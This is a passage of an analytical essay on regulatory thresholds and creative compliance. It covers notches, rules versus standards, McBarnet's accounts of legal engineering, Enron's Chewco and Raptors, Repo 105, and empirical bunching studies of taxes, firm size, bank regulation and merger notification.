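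A lawmaker can remove the jump without making the law uncertain. If the council charged 5 for each bed from 90 up to 110, with no court involved, a risk-neutral owner would behave exactly as she does when the cut-off is somewhere between 90 and 110. *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Goldin and Fox, 2020) studies this choice in taxation. A sliding scale still has a kink where the charge begins, meaning that the slope of the owner's costs changes there but the level doesn't jump. The few owners who wanted between 90 and 92.5 beds will stop at the kink. Many duties, however, can't be divided. A firm can't half register with an authority or half follow a simplified set of accounting rules, and Slemrod considers notches inevitable in such cases.

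### Rare transactions that become common

Hostel owners who relabel, unlike those who shrink, are a problem for the cost analysis. Kaplow would leave rare cases to a standard, but David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a rule can make a rare transaction common as soon as it becomes profitable.

Suppose five hostels in the city have always had two owners, one for each half of the building, because of an old inheritance. The council counts them and sensibly decides that split ownership isn't worth a separate provision, so its rule treats each half as a hostel. Splitting a building now saves 100 and costs 36, so the rule itself makes the council's count out of date, and within a few years 300 hostels have two owners.

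This matters less in accident law than in tax, because people don't seek out unusual accidents but do look for unusual transactions that the drafter left out, which advisers can then sell to many clients. If the council adds a provision on split ownership, owners can try long leases, and then something else. Each new provision adds to the cost of writing the rule, which the earlier calculation counted only once. Under a standard, a court can treat the two halves as one hostel the first time the question comes up, which gives the other 299 owners less reason to try. Weisbach concluded that standards have an advantage in tax that the usual cost comparison leaves out.

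### Acting on the most favourable reading

The reply is that an aggressive party can exploit a vague text too, by adopting the reading that suits her best and waiting to see whether anyone objects.

Suppose an owner can relabel for 36 instead of buying sprinklers for 100, but the law lets a court disregard the relabelling and charge her 100 anyway. Her expected cost of relabelling is 36 plus 100 times the chance of losing in court, so relabelling is worthwhile if she thinks that chance is below 64 per cent. If her lawyer puts it at 30 per cent, she expects to pay 66 and relabels, but if he puts it at 70 per cent, she expects to pay 106 and buys the sprinklers. Two owners with identical buildings may therefore make different choices. Because people tend to overrate their own side of a dispute, more owners will relabel than a neutral reading of the law would justify.

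Even so, relabelling is less attractive under the vague rule than under one that plainly allowed it, and to that extent Weisbach is right. The reply to him is stronger where people had no way around the old rule. Under the sharp line, an owner with 130 beds who can't relabel has to install sprinklers. Under a duty on "large" hostels, she can argue that 130 isn't large for a city hostel. If she thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of winning, her expected cost falls from 100 to 60 without her rearranging anything. A vague rule makes some previously safe schemes risky, but it also makes some plain breaches arguable. Which effect matters more depends on how many people were avoiding the old rule and how many it clearly caught.

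On the second group, *Probabilistic Compliance* gives the reply some theoretical support. It finds that people tend to take more compliant positions when there is less uncertainty. It also finds that the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time, and that a regulator can respond either by clarifying the law or by restating that it is still ambiguous. The second response is closer to Weisbach's view. Slemrod describes a related process in American tax law, which uses a twenty-factor test to distinguish employees from independent contractors. Rulings gradually show which combinations of factors fall on which side, and he expects bunching once that is clear. A vague text may therefore resist gaming best while it is new.

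Enforcement matters at least as much as wording. If the council challenges only one relabelled hostel in five and wins four-fifths of those cases, an owner has a 16 per cent chance of losing. Relabelling then costs her 52 on average, and a vague law barely deters her. To make relabelling unprofitable at those odds, the council would have to charge losers more than 400, four times the cost of the sprinklers. McBarnet's creative compliers usually face far smaller penalties.

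Heavier penalties would change their calculation, but would also frighten owners who weren't trying to avoid the rule. In the table above, doubling the payment made the owner who wanted 95 beds give up five of them. The council could reserve the heavy penalty for owners who disguised their hostels and charge the others only the ordinary cost. A court would then have to decide whether an owner split her building to escape the rule, and the five families with the old inheritance could face the heavy penalty if the court didn't believe them.

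## How do lawyers and accountants build compliance with the letter alone?

The hostel owner who relabelled her building paid 36 to do it, and much of that would have gone to lawyers and accountants. They tend to read the text first, then design an arrangement that fits it, get a written legal opinion that it works, and put a commercial reason for it on file. The client then uses the arrangement, and the designers may sell it to others. If an official objects, they say it is perfectly legal.

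### Reading the text

McBarnet describes how advisers look for gaps, exemptions and fixed definitions, then rearrange the client's affairs to fit them. In two of her British cases, little had to change in practice.

National insurance is a payroll charge that British employers and employees both pay. None was due on shares, so financial firms began paying part of salaries as large bonuses in shares, which employees could immediately sell for cash. The government extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Employers switched to fine wine, which also had a clear value and a ready market but was not traded on a recognised exchange. The government had wanted to catch pay that was as good as cash, but its new rule described a feature of shares instead, so advisers could work out from the wording what to pay people in next.

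The second case concerns value added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses can reclaim on the things they buy. When the UK moved to put VAT on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT as a commercial enterprise, and sold the institution hot water, which carried no VAT. If the fuel costs 100,000 and the tax is 10 per cent, an institution that buys its own fuel pays 110,000. The company pays the same but reclaims 10,000, so it can sell the hot water for little more than 100,000.

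The boiler scheme didn't depend on a drafting mistake, because Parliament intended both that businesses could reclaim VAT and that water would be free of it. To stop the scheme, the government would have had to tax water or let officials ask why a university had sold its boilers.

In banking, reading the law this way is part of developing a product. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, quotes a lawyer who said that traders ask clients what they need, work out a price, and only then ask "what legal hurdles are there?" Another lawyer said that if the law was inconvenient to a proposal, "the lawyer must get round it".

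### The orphan subsidiary

British parent companies had to publish accounts that included their subsidiaries, so that shareholders and lenders could see the profits and debts of everything the parent controlled. In the 1980s many well-known companies used orphan subsidiaries, which they controlled but could leave out of these accounts.

Under section 736(1) of the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if either of two things was true:

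- A owned more than half of B's equity capital.
- A controlled the composition of B's board of directors.

One simple design avoided both tests. B issued ordinary shares and preference shares in equal amounts. A took the ordinary shares and its bank took the preference shares, so A owned no more than half the capital. A and the bank each appointed half the directors, so A didn't control who sat on the board. But each of A's directors had two votes and each of the bank's had one. On a board of six, A's directors had six votes to the bank's three, so A won whenever the two sides disagreed.

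Both tests were proxies for control. A company that owns most of another company's shares or appoints most of its directors usually controls it, and an auditor can check either fact from documents. The designers changed both facts without giving up control. A's 50 per cent holding was right at the threshold, like the hostels with exactly 100 beds, although the hostel owners had made a real change by closing some rooms.

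Borrowing through an orphan can keep a company's reported debts within its bank's limit. Suppose A has debts of 100 and equity of 100, and its bank can demand repayment if debts exceed 1.5 times equity. A wants to borrow another 100 for a risky takeover. If A or an ordinary subsidiary borrows the money, the group accounts show debts of 200 and the bank can call in its loan. If an orphan borrows it, the accounts still show debts of 100. McBarnet adds that the healthier figures could raise the share price and the directors' performance pay.

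Advisers even argued that the law obliged directors to leave an orphan out of their group accounts. They relied on the Argyll case of 1981 and a Department of Trade statement that followed it. In that case, a court convicted directors for including a company in their group accounts before they had fully acquired it. The directors had argued that they already controlled the company and that including it gave a truer picture. The Department then stated that companies must keep strictly to the legal definitions. Parliament replaced the two tests with a broader definition in 1989, but companies found ways around that too.

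### Several sets of rules at once

A design becomes more complicated when it has to satisfy more than one regulator. The first international agreement on bank capital, made in Basel in 1988, treated shareholders' equity as the safest class of capital because a bank never has to repay it. Investors wanted something safer for themselves. In 1989 one bank issued preference shares that were legally permanent and whose dividends it could suspend if it got into trouble, but in practice it could redeem them after five years. Later instruments, known as hybrid capital, were meant to count as equity for the banking supervisor and as debt for the tax authority, so that the bank could deduct the payments from its taxable profit.

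Each solution can create a new problem. A separate company may take a loan off the bank's books but incur a tax, and avoiding the tax may require a third company in another country. McBarnet argues that this process produced much of the complexity that bankers blamed after the 2008 crash, when they said nobody had understood the products. One lawyer told her the deals were "hellishly structured". Another spoke of a "fog" that regulators couldn't see through, and McBarnet says designers sometimes create it for that purpose. Her interviews are good evidence that lawyers worked this way, but they can't show how much of the complexity came from avoiding rules and how much from the finance itself.

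### Opinions and fraud insurance

Once the scheme is designed, the client asks a barrister or law firm for an opinion on how the law should treat it, given a stated set of facts. The opinion doesn't bind a court or a tax authority, but the client wants it partly as protection if the scheme fails.

McBarnet (1991), in *Whiter Than White Collar Crime*, interviewed 105 people who dealt with British tax avoidance, including judges, barristers, merchant bankers, Inland Revenue officers and promoters of schemes. She found that in a complicated deal, minimal disclosure can be enough for a client to escape a charge of evasion, even if the client's reading of the law turns out to be wrong. A lawyer's opinion gives further protection because it suggests that the client was trying to find out what the law required, and clients can shop around for a favourable one.

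This is why McBarnet compares the practice to insurance against a charge of fraud. The client pays for advice beforehand, and if the scheme fails, she owes the tax but doesn't face prosecution. As with the relabelled hostels, a scheme with a good chance of failing can still be worth trying if the client would owe only the tax if it failed.

The protection is limited because an opinion covers only the facts the lawyer was given. If those facts are false, or the client left out something important, the opinion describes a different deal from the one that took place.

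### Minutes, sales and the defence

The recorded reasons for a scheme therefore matter. When British judges rejected a circular tax scheme in the Ramsay case, they remarked that it had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Advisers gave later schemes a business purpose, with "careful minuting" to record it, as one of them told McBarnet. They also spread the steps over a longer period and left some uncertain. The minutes may record a genuine reason or one that somebody thought of after designing the tax saving, and an inspector who has only the minutes can't easily tell which.

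A design that works for one client will often work for others. The head of compliance at a major bank complained to McBarnet about "snake oil salesmen" from investment banks, who pressed young directors to buy schemes by saying everyone else had them. Banks also acted as the independent third party that a structure needed, or briefly bought a client's liabilities so that they were off the client's books on the date that counted. One department of a bank could be selling a company a way to hide its debts while another was lending to it on condition that its debts stayed low.

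The people who build these schemes call them legal in public, but in interviews with McBarnet they described some of their work as "bullish" or "sailing close to the wind". Some were surprised when those schemes succeeded. If the authority doesn't challenge a scheme, advisers can treat that as approval and base the next scheme on it.

### Enron and the 3 per cent test

Enron, an energy company, wanted to fund new businesses without showing more debt, which could have damaged its credit rating. It made heavy use of special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships with a narrow task, such as holding one group of assets. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined some of these deals for Enron's board. Under US accounting practice, Enron could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested equity worth at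 least 3 per cent of its assets, and kept that equity at risk throughout.

So an entity could get up to 97 per cent of its money from loans, and Enron could guarantee some of them. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, regarded 3 per cent as a minimum and thought some entities might need more.

Chewco failed even this test. Enron and CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, owned an investment partnership called JEDI, which stayed off Enron's balance sheet because the two controlled it jointly. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS for $383 million and needed a new partner, Chewco, to keep JEDI off its books. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, offered to manage Chewco, but lawyers advised him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow but wasn't a senior officer, took the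 role instead, so the disclosure duty no longer applied. Enron's code of conduct still required its chairman to approve Kopper's role, and the investigators found no evidence that he had.

Chewco's money came from three places:

| Source | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Barclays loan, guaranteed by Enron | 240 |
| Advance from JEDI itself | 132 |
| Equity | 11.5 |
| Total | 383.5 |

The equity was almost exactly 3 per cent of the total, but Enron hadn't found any outside investors to provide it. Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays lent the other $11.4 million to two companies behind Chewco. In the documents, these loans were "certificates" and the interest was "yield", so that the bank could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say this wasn't unusual at the time.

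Up to this point, Enron could at least argue that it had met the letter of the 3 per cent test. But Barclays then insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security. Money that a lender can recover from a cash deposit isn't at risk, so at most $4.9 million of the equity counted, or about 1.3 per cent. Enron should have included Chewco and JEDI in its accounts from the day the deal closed.

The control test was harder to settle. Kopper had accepted some limits on his powers and transferred part of his interest to a friend. The investigators thought these changes might have been enough, though the issue was "not free from doubt". The numerical equity test was still easier to apply four years after the deal. Enron had been able to design Chewco's equity around a bright line, but once the cash deposit came to light, both Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, agreed that Chewco had fallen short.

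In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts. Adding Chewco and JEDI to them reduced its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million in total, and increased its reported debt by between $561 million and $711 million in each of those years. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month later, although other losses had also shaken investors.

Whether anyone broke the rule on purpose is less clear. According to Hart Energy's *Enron's SPEs, Andersen, SEC and FASB*, Andersen's chief executive said that the firm had misjudged the accounting for a smaller entity, but that its team on Chewco apparently "was not provided critical information". The investigators couldn't confirm or disprove this because Andersen and several of the main participants declined to discuss it. They found that Andersen had charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its normal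 audit fees.

The Raptors were a set of entities that promised to cover Enron's losses on its investments. Fastow's partnership supplied the outside equity, but the Raptors would have to pay Enron mostly out of Enron's own stock. In the second half of 2000, they provided $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings. When the investments and the stock fell together, the Raptors couldn't pay. The investigators' accounting advisers thought the accounting was improper. Chewco's shortfall could be shown by arithmetic, but showing that the Raptors' accounting was improper required an argument about who really bore the risk.

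Enron executives also committed fraud, but many of the company's devices were common. McBarnet reports that at a bond industry meeting in 2002, someone asked the head of the SEC how the market could distinguish "what we do and what Enron did", and he had no ready answer. When American accounting authorities tightened the rules on such entities in 2003, one international bank published an analysis of possible ways round them. The bank suggested spreading the interests in an entity among so many parties that none held a majority. The "holy grail", it said, was a way of measuring those interests that would spread them on paper but leave the economic risks and benefits where they were.

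### Repo 105 and the KPMG shelters

In 1999 Enron sold interests in seven assets to Fastow's partnerships near the end of two financial quarters, then bought five of them back. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, used repurchase agreements, or repos, to similar effect. In a repo, a firm sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon. This amounts to a secured loan, and the securities normally stay on the firm's balance sheet. In Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth about 105 for every 100 of cash and recorded the transfer as a sale.

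Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 and equity of 50, so its assets are 20 times its equity. It raises 100 through a repo and uses the cash to repay other debts. In an ordinary repo, the securities and the promise to repay stay on its books, so the ratio is still 20. If it records the repo as a sale, its assets fall to 900 and the ratio to 18 (ignoring the extra 5 of collateral). After the reporting date, it can borrow again, buy the securities back and return to 20. The Baseline Scenario's *A Whiff of Repo 105* (2010) says Lehman hid $50 billion this way. It also warns that the device may distract from the much larger market in ordinary repos, which it blames for the crisis.

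Lehman relied on an English law firm's opinion that the transfers were true sales under English law. Even if the opinion was right, it left open whether American accounting rules allowed Lehman to record a sale, and whether investors had a fair picture of its debts. Lehman's claim to compliance was weakest on the second question, because a transfer can be a valid sale in English law and still mislead investors who don't know that the seller has promised to buy the securities back.

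The accounting firm KPMG went further with tax shelters that it sold to wealthy Americans. The shelters produced large paper losses that clients could set against their income, and the supporting documents presented the deals as investments. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case and drop it if the firm meets certain conditions. The shelters stopped being creative compliance when the documents became untrue. A client who openly wants only a tax loss can argue that the law allows it. But if the paperwork falsely says she expected to make a profit, a tax opinion that relies on it no longer protects anyone who knew it was false.

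### The wording and the attitude

McBarnet blames both the law, because people can argue about what almost any words mean, and the attitude that treats the law as raw material. The orphan subsidiary required that attitude as well as the definition in the 1985 Act that made it possible, since many directors could have read the same definition and simply included the companies they controlled in the group accounts.

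She gives the attitude more weight. In her view, banks would have looked for a way round the capital rules however regulators had written them, so better drafting can make this harder but can't prevent it. She also thinks persuading people that they should comply isn't enough. Britain's Inland Revenue planned to promote paying tax as a "badge of good citizenship", but clients with a lawyer's opinion already believe, or can claim, that they have complied.

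In *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, Cornut St-Pierre studies documents about a tax scheme that KPMG's Canadian office designed. She suggests that elite tax lawyers experience law as an activity that rules make possible, and as private know-how. Outsiders lack that know-how and struggle to challenge a scheme's legality, so they complain about its morality instead. She thinks many schemes are legally more fragile than the public assumes.

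The attitude thesis is hard to test. McBarnet spoke mostly to people in and around this work, and didn't compare groups with different attitudes under the same rule. Money could explain much of what she found, since a lawyer who respects the law may still design a scheme for a large enough fee, and one who considers it a nuisance may stop if the penalties rise. Her remedy also requires people to be able to identify a law's purpose. She concedes that judging compliance by a law's policy as well as its words is problematic in many ways.

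Still, I would not dismiss the thesis, because incentives alone don't explain why people who would never hide income feel free to rearrange it.

### What limits the practice

Cost is the most direct limit on avoidance. A banking lawyer told McBarnet that a product's potential depended on what it would cost to get round the legal, tax and accounting difficulties. Lawmakers may therefore only need to make avoidance cost more than it saves, even if it remains possible. This works less well against large firms, which can spread the cost of a design over many deals.

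Reputation is a weaker limit on clients, because of the fraud insurance. Advisers run larger risks. A jury convicted Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. But that charge was for destroying documents. McBarnet (2006) argues in *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* that the government's enforcement strategy in the Enron cases didn't directly address creative compliance.

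The deferred prosecution agreements with banks that had helped Enron required committees of senior executives from each of a bank's disciplines to approve a complex deal unanimously before it went ahead. Merrill Lynch's agreement applied this review to all complex structured deals that other companies made with it. McBarnet suggests that regulators could set the same standards for a bank's own deals. The agreements also barred deals intended to have a "misleading" effect on a client's accounts, so an executive couldn't approve one merely because it was technically lawful.

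Such committees may themselves become a formality. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec finds little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduce misconduct. A firm can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, and courts find it hard to tell whether the programme actually works.

Disclosure duties make it harder to rely on a partial account of the facts. Fastow did not run Chewco himself because Enron would have had to tell shareholders, but the duty depended on seniority, so a more junior employee could take his place. Enron did disclose its dealings with Fastow's later partnerships, but Powers and colleagues found those disclosures "obtuse" and thought they failed to convey what was really going on.

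## How much gaming of thresholds has been measured?

Economists have measured responses to thresholds most closely in tax records, which cover so many people that even a small cluster of incomes near a threshold is visible. They can't observe what each person would have earned without the threshold, so they estimate it from people whose incomes are further from it.

### Counting the pile and the gap

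Kleven and Waseem (2012) explain the method in detail in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier version of their paper on Pakistan. They sort taxpayers into income bands 100 rupees wide and count the people in each. They fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold, and then extend the curve across those bands. The curve estimates how many people would be in each band if the threshold didn't exist. They compare this with the actual counts to find how many more people are just below the threshold, and how many fewer are just above it.

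These counts can be used to calculate the most beds any owner gave up. In the hostel example, 20 owners preferred each size and an extra 200 hostels ended up at 100 beds, so the answer is 200 divided by 20, or 10 beds.

Now suppose that half of the owners who wanted between 100 and 110 beds never heard about the rule, or couldn't close rooms in time. The pile falls to 100 hostels and the same division gives 5 beds, which understates how willing owners are to shrink. The number of hostels just above the threshold can be used to correct this. Hardly anyone would choose to pay for sprinklers to keep one extra bed, so if there are 10 hostels with 101 beds where the curve predicts 20, half of the owners aren't responding. Dividing 5 by a half gives 10 beds again.

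Tax notches allow a stricter version of this check. Suppose the tax rate on a person's whole income rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent at 300,000 rupees. Someone who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000. Someone who earns 305,000 keeps only about 282,100, and would have to earn about 308,100 to keep 285,000. Nobody who understood the tax and could freely adjust her income would choose to earn an amount between 300,000 and 308,100, however much she likes her job. The people who remain in that range didn't respond to the notch, for whatever reason.

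Kleven and Waseem regard the corrected figure as a lower bound, because people further above the threshold gain less by moving and so are probably even less likely to move. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* finds in simulations that the usual methods can also underestimate how strongly people would respond without obstacles to moving, and give too much confidence in the result.

### Piles with other causes

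Lawmakers tend to put thresholds at round numbers, which people also tend to report, so some of the pile at a threshold may come from rounding. Almost 60 per cent of self-employed taxpayers in Pakistan reported an income in exact thousands, against about 8 per cent of wage earners. More people report 240,000 rupees than 230,000, because 240,000 is 20,000 a month. To account for rounding, Kleven and Waseem looked separately at people who didn't report round numbers. They also used the piles at round numbers without a notch, such as 250,000, to estimate how much of the pile at a notch was only rounding.

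A second law may start at the same value. Pakistani wage earners with pay below 500,000 rupees could skip filing a tax return if their employer had reported the pay and they had no other income or deductions. This gave them a reason to stay below 500,000 even without the jump in tax. In 2008 the government let wage earners choose a schedule without jumps, which in effect removed the old ones. The piles of wage earners just below the jumps then disappeared, except perhaps for a very small one at 500,000, where the filing exemption still applied. This is good evidence that the jumps had caused the other piles.

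### Real and reported changes

As with the hostels, the pile alone doesn't separate real changes from changes on paper, so Kleven and Waseem compared wage earners' taxable income with the wages their employers reported. Taxable income also reflects other earnings and deductions, which the taxpayer reports and can more easily misstate. The pile in wages was about two-thirds as large as the one in taxable income, so about two-thirds of the response seems to have been real.

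This estimate of the real share could be too high if some employers helped their staff to misreport. It could also be too low, since people who worked less to bring their total income under the threshold may not have had wages close to it. It is still larger than one would expect from Slemrod's ordering of responses. But wage earners have the least room to misreport, and the same comparison isn't possible for the self-employed, because no employer reports their income.

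In terms of the five responses to the hostel rule, the wage earners mostly stopped just short of the line, and the rest changed the measurement or broke the law. Neither group avoided a harm, since the tax was meant to raise money and the government lost some of it either way.

Another notch in Pakistan gave people a reason to relabel income. The law treated anyone who got at least half of her income from self-employment as self-employed, and taxed all her income at substantially higher rates. Taxpayers bunched just below one half, and their number dropped sharply above it, but the bunch was much smaller than the number missing above. Many people seem to have moved well below the line, like the owners who split a hostel into two of 70 beds. Others reported a share of exactly one half, so the higher rates applied to them. They may have had poor records and entered the same amount in both boxes,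 or they may have been trying to qualify for the lower rates and misread the rule.

### Firms and banks that stay small

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these laws from data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They compared firms' actual sizes with the sizes their model predicts without the laws, and found a cost equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Because so many laws begin at the same size, the estimate covers them all together and doesn't show which ones employers most want to avoid.

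Firm sizes alone don't show whether an employer stayed below the threshold by stopping hiring at 49 or by moving some staff into a second company. In an earlier version of the study, Garicano and colleagues estimated the economic loss at under 1 per cent of GDP if wages can adjust, and above 5 per cent if they can't fall. In both cases, small firms gained and the largest losses fell on workers, whom the laws were meant to help.

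American banks also grow more slowly as they approach a size threshold. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 placed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further duties on those above $50 billion. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest rates than other banks.

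Many banks delayed crossing the threshold. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* finds that banks took in deposits more slowly as they neared $10 billion, then sped up as they crossed, mainly by buying other banks.

The extra cost of crossing a threshold may be modest. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, estimated it from how many banks bunched just below the threshold, and their figure was much lower than what banks reported. For a bank just above $50 billion, they estimated about $4 million a year, of which only $1 million was due to the $50 billion threshold. These figures come from a summary in the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring* (2026), which also examines what happened when regulators moved the threshold.

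In 2019 regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Before the change, about three-quarters of the quarterly observations of banks with $40 billion to $60 billion in assets were below $50 billion. Afterwards, the cluster below $50 billion shrank and a new one formed just below $100 billion, with a weaker one below $250 billion. Banks also grew past $50 billion at roughly twice the earlier rate. The samples at the higher thresholds are very small, and the Cleveland Fed study uses banks' reported total assets, so it doesn't separate real changes in size from changes in reporting.

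The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* argues that a simple test of asset size leaves little opportunity for regulatory arbitrage but can create a distorting "cliff". This fits the evidence fairly well. A bank that takes fewer deposits to stay below the threshold really is smaller, which slightly reduces the danger if the danger comes from size. But borrowers bear some of the cost through higher rates.

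### Mergers priced below the notification line

In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust authorities before completing a merger above a certain value. The threshold was $50 million in 2001 and has since changed each year in line with national income. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, studied 19,886 deals announced between 2001 and early 2020. They sorted the deals into $2.5 million bands by how far each was from that year's threshold. The band just below the threshold contained 176 deals, and the band just above contained 96.

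They estimated the expected number of deals in each band by averaging the two bands next to it. This is rough here because the two bands at the threshold are neighbours. The expected number just below the threshold is too low because the average includes the depleted band above, and the expected number just above is too high because the average includes the pile of deals below. Their figures imply that the next bands out contained about 146 and 106 deals. The last column uses a straight line between those two numbers, which gives a cleaner comparison.

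| Band | Actual deals | Expected, from neighbouring bands | Expected, from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 176 | 121 | 133 |
| Just above the threshold | 96 | 141 | 119 |

The excess below the threshold falls from 55 deals (45 per cent) to 43 deals (about a third), which is still within the range of 28 to 45 per cent that Kepler and colleagues give.

The pile is unlikely to be an accident. The threshold moves every year, so round numbers can't easily explain the pile. No such pile appeared at the next year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which were always exempt. Kepler and colleagues also tried 50 invented thresholds, and only one produced a stronger result than the real one.

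Buyers seem to have kept deals below the threshold partly by paying less and partly by changing how they counted the price. Some of the price can be an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs, and the parties have some freedom in how they value it. Earnouts appeared in 16 per cent of deals just below the threshold and 11 per cent of those just above. The target's chief executive had a continuing financial tie to the buyer in 80 per cent of deals just below the threshold and 68 per cent of those just above. A manager who expects a job after the deal may be more willing to accept a lower price for the shareholders.

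These deals hid possible harm from the authorities. After mergers between direct competitors, the industry's average gross margin rose by 1.1 percentage points more when the deal was just below the threshold than when it was just above. Kepler and colleagues also found that rivals raised prices after one consumer products deal just below the threshold, but not after two others that weren't just below it. Three deals are too few to support a firm conclusion, so the margin result is the better evidence.

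Where Congress set the merger notification threshold probably mattered more than the gaming around it. When Congress raised it from $15 million to $50 million in 2000, notifications fell by 79 per cent in three years. Kepler and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Thomas Wollmann that the change led to as many as 324 additional mergers a year between firms in the same industry. By comparison, the cluster of deals just below the threshold amounts to about 50 in 19 years. Most of the mergers that went unreported didn't need to be priced to avoid notification, because Congress had exempted them.

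### Guarantees written to fit the capital rule

Banks' response to capital rules before the 2008 crisis was much larger, and it wouldn't show up in a count of banks by size. Many banks set up conduits, separate companies that bought mortgages and other long-term assets with money raised from selling commercial paper, a form of very short-term debt. Investors wanted the bank to guarantee repayment.

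The rules distinguished two main kinds of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and it needed as much capital as if it owned the assets itself. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay investors only if the assets were not in default. In the United States, a liquidity guarantee required no capital at first, and from 2004 it required a tenth as much as a credit guarantee.

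Banks wrote liquidity guarantees that worked almost like credit guarantees. The banks defined default by a measure that changed slowly, such as a credit rating or the share of borrowers who had fallen behind. Half of the commercial paper was due within 28 days, so investors could nearly always get their money back before the assets counted as in default.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered from 2001 to 2009. At the start of 2007, liquidity guarantees covered $753 billion of the conduits' commercial paper, or 61 per cent, and credit guarantees covered 13 per cent. Banks with little equity for their size issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, but they didn't issue more paper of the kinds that brought no capital relief. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where liquidity guarantees didn't reduce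 the capital requirement, set up no conduits.

This was repackaging, the third of the five responses. The loans were in another company, but the bank still bore most of the risk. In August 2007, investors stopped renewing the paper. Everyone with a liquidity guarantee got their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value. Citigroup's conduits had issued $92.7 billion of paper, slightly more than the bank's core capital of $90.9 billion.

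### People who do not respond

Just above Pakistan's tax notches, people could have kept more by earning less, but about 90 per cent of wage earners and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed in those ranges didn't respond. Kleven and Waseem estimate that the clusters of taxpayers just below the notches would otherwise have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed.

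One reason is that many of them had little to gain. In the example above, someone earning 305,000 rupees could keep about 2,900 more, or about 1 per cent of her income, by earning 5,000 less. She may not think this is worth raising with her employer. Chetty, in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, uses this idea to measure such obstacles by how large a loss people will put up with before they adjust.

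Others probably didn't understand the tax. People who had filed returns before were less likely to end up just above a notch, and people who had made the mistake once tended to make it again. If experience explains the difference, more people may respond to a threshold as it gets older.

Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the mergers expected just above the threshold still appeared there, depending on which column of the table is right. Many of these buyers may have had nothing to fear from a review, and others may have worried about getting caught avoiding one. Wollmann found no cluster of deals just below the threshold among mergers of kidney dialysis companies, and attributed this to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification.

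Large banks didn't all behave alike either. Five grew past $100 billion after that became a threshold, compared with four in the period before. Wells Fargo had almost no exposure to conduits in 2007, although it had to follow the same American capital rules as Citigroup.

### What makes a response large

When getting below a threshold requires a real change, such as working less or accepting a lower price, most cases just above it stay there. The share that moves below is about 10 per cent for Pakistani wage earners, 20 to 50 per cent for the self-employed, and 20 to 30 per cent for American mergers. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the merger figure includes buyers who had no reason to avoid a review. They may also be higher than at an ordinary threshold, since researchers tend to study thresholds where they expect cases to cluster just below the line.

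A bigger jump in tax or regulation at a threshold produces more bunching below it. Among the self-employed in Pakistan, bunching was greater where the tax rate rose by 2.5 percentage points than at the previous notch, where it rose by one point. When the government replaced the notches for wage earners with a schedule without jumps, the new thresholds produced little or no bunching, even though the tax on each extra rupee rose steeply. The weaker bunching of banks at $250 billion is consistent with this, because crossing that line mostly tightens duties a bank already has, while crossing $100 billion adds new ones.

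The difficulty of adjusting matters at least as much. Kleven and Waseem found that the self-employed bunched more at thresholds than wage earners mostly because of the obstacles that wage earners face. If both could adjust freely, the self-employed would respond only somewhat more. The banks with conduits only had to choose one form of guarantee over another, and they could use the same wording for billions of dollars of assets.

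The evidence on advice is weaker. In the Pakistani data, experience and sophistication are associated with fewer mistakes, and *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* found that the obstacles differ between South African firms with and without paid tax practitioners. But companies buying other companies generally have good lawyers, and most deals just above the threshold still went ahead above it. Advice probably makes the most difference when a change of wording is enough, as it was for the conduits. Such changes are also the hardest to find by counting cases near a line, so the bunching studies may miss some of the worst gaming.

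## What happens when the regulated party runs the test?

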